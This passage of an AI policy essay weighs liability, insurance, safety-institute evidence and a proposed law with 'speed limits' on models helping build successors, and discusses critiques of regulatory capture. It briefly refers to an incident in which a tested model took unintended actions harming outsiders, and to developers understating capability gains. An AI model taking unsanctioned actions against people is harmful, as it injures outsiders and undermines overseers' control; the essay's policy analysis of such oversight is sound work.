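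Both conditions matter for the worst AI risks. If an accident does harm H, the company has assets A, and the chance that a court makes it pay is q, the company expects to pay:

q × min(H, A)

Suppose a pandemic does $10 trillion of harm, the responsible company is worth $1 trillion and q is 0.5. The company expects to pay $500 billion, only 5% of the harm, so it has far too little reason to prevent the pandemic. With the same q, it expects to pay for half the harm from a $1 billion hacking incident. Liability is therefore much better suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face than to catastrophes.

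Compulsory insurance could help by creating demand for tests before anything went wrong, since insurers would want evidence about a company's safeguards before setting a price. But insurers have almost no data for pricing a catastrophe, and even for nuclear power the US government caps what the industry has to pay.

Courts also need somebody to establish what happened and what a careful company would have done. An institute's published practices could provide a standard, and its warnings could show that a harm was foreseeable. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it not to give AISI voluntary access, because any flaws AISI finds could be used against the company in court. A law could keep the institute's reports out of court, but then victims would lose some of the best evidence.

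Deciding who should pay may also be hard. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. In AISI's own incident that July, AISI tested Anthropic's model under unsafe conditions that AISI had set up. Making Anthropic pay the whole cost would discourage it from lending AISI such models again. If AISI shared the liability, it would have more reason to secure its tests. SAFE's drafters could specify how to divide responsibility when an outside tester runs the model.

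### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would combine several of these arrangements. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could also block risky training. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

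Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

Suppose each new generation of models takes 180 days to develop and needs the previous generation's help from the start. A developer then produces about 2.0 generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would cut that to between 1.4 and 1.5, and a 14-day wait only to 1.9. The longer wait would matter more if AI made research much faster, because it would limit the developer to about four to six generations a year even if the research took no time. In reality the effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

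This speed limit would set the United States back more in a race with China than the present 30-day review does, because it would slow research as well as sales. Two waits a year would total four to six months, which is most of an American lead of six to nine months if Chinese developers did not wait too. Amodei would respond by seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls, so the plan's appeal depends largely on whether that coordination works.

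The plan has little support in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cool reception outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, since Anthropic is among the few companies that could easily afford the auditors and embedded evaluators. Making every developer wait equally long would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead.

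Critics who want stricter rules distrust Anthropic for other reasons. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry police itself. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked bill the company had circulated was much weaker than FRONTIER. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the bill would have let the government act only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

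Amodei's November plan seems stronger than that draft, and the speed limit is an odd choice for a company that wants only to protect its lead. Whether the limit would protect that lead depends on what triggers it. If "much stronger" means stronger than any model in the world, the leader would have to wait and rivals could catch up. If it means stronger than the company's own last model, every company would have to wait and the leader would benefit more. Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by choosing the first definition.

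Either definition requires someone to measure how strong a new model is, and the developer has a reason to understate the improvement. An institute could make that judgement instead. If the law gave it access, the institute would also have two or three months to test the model before the model began helping to build its successor.
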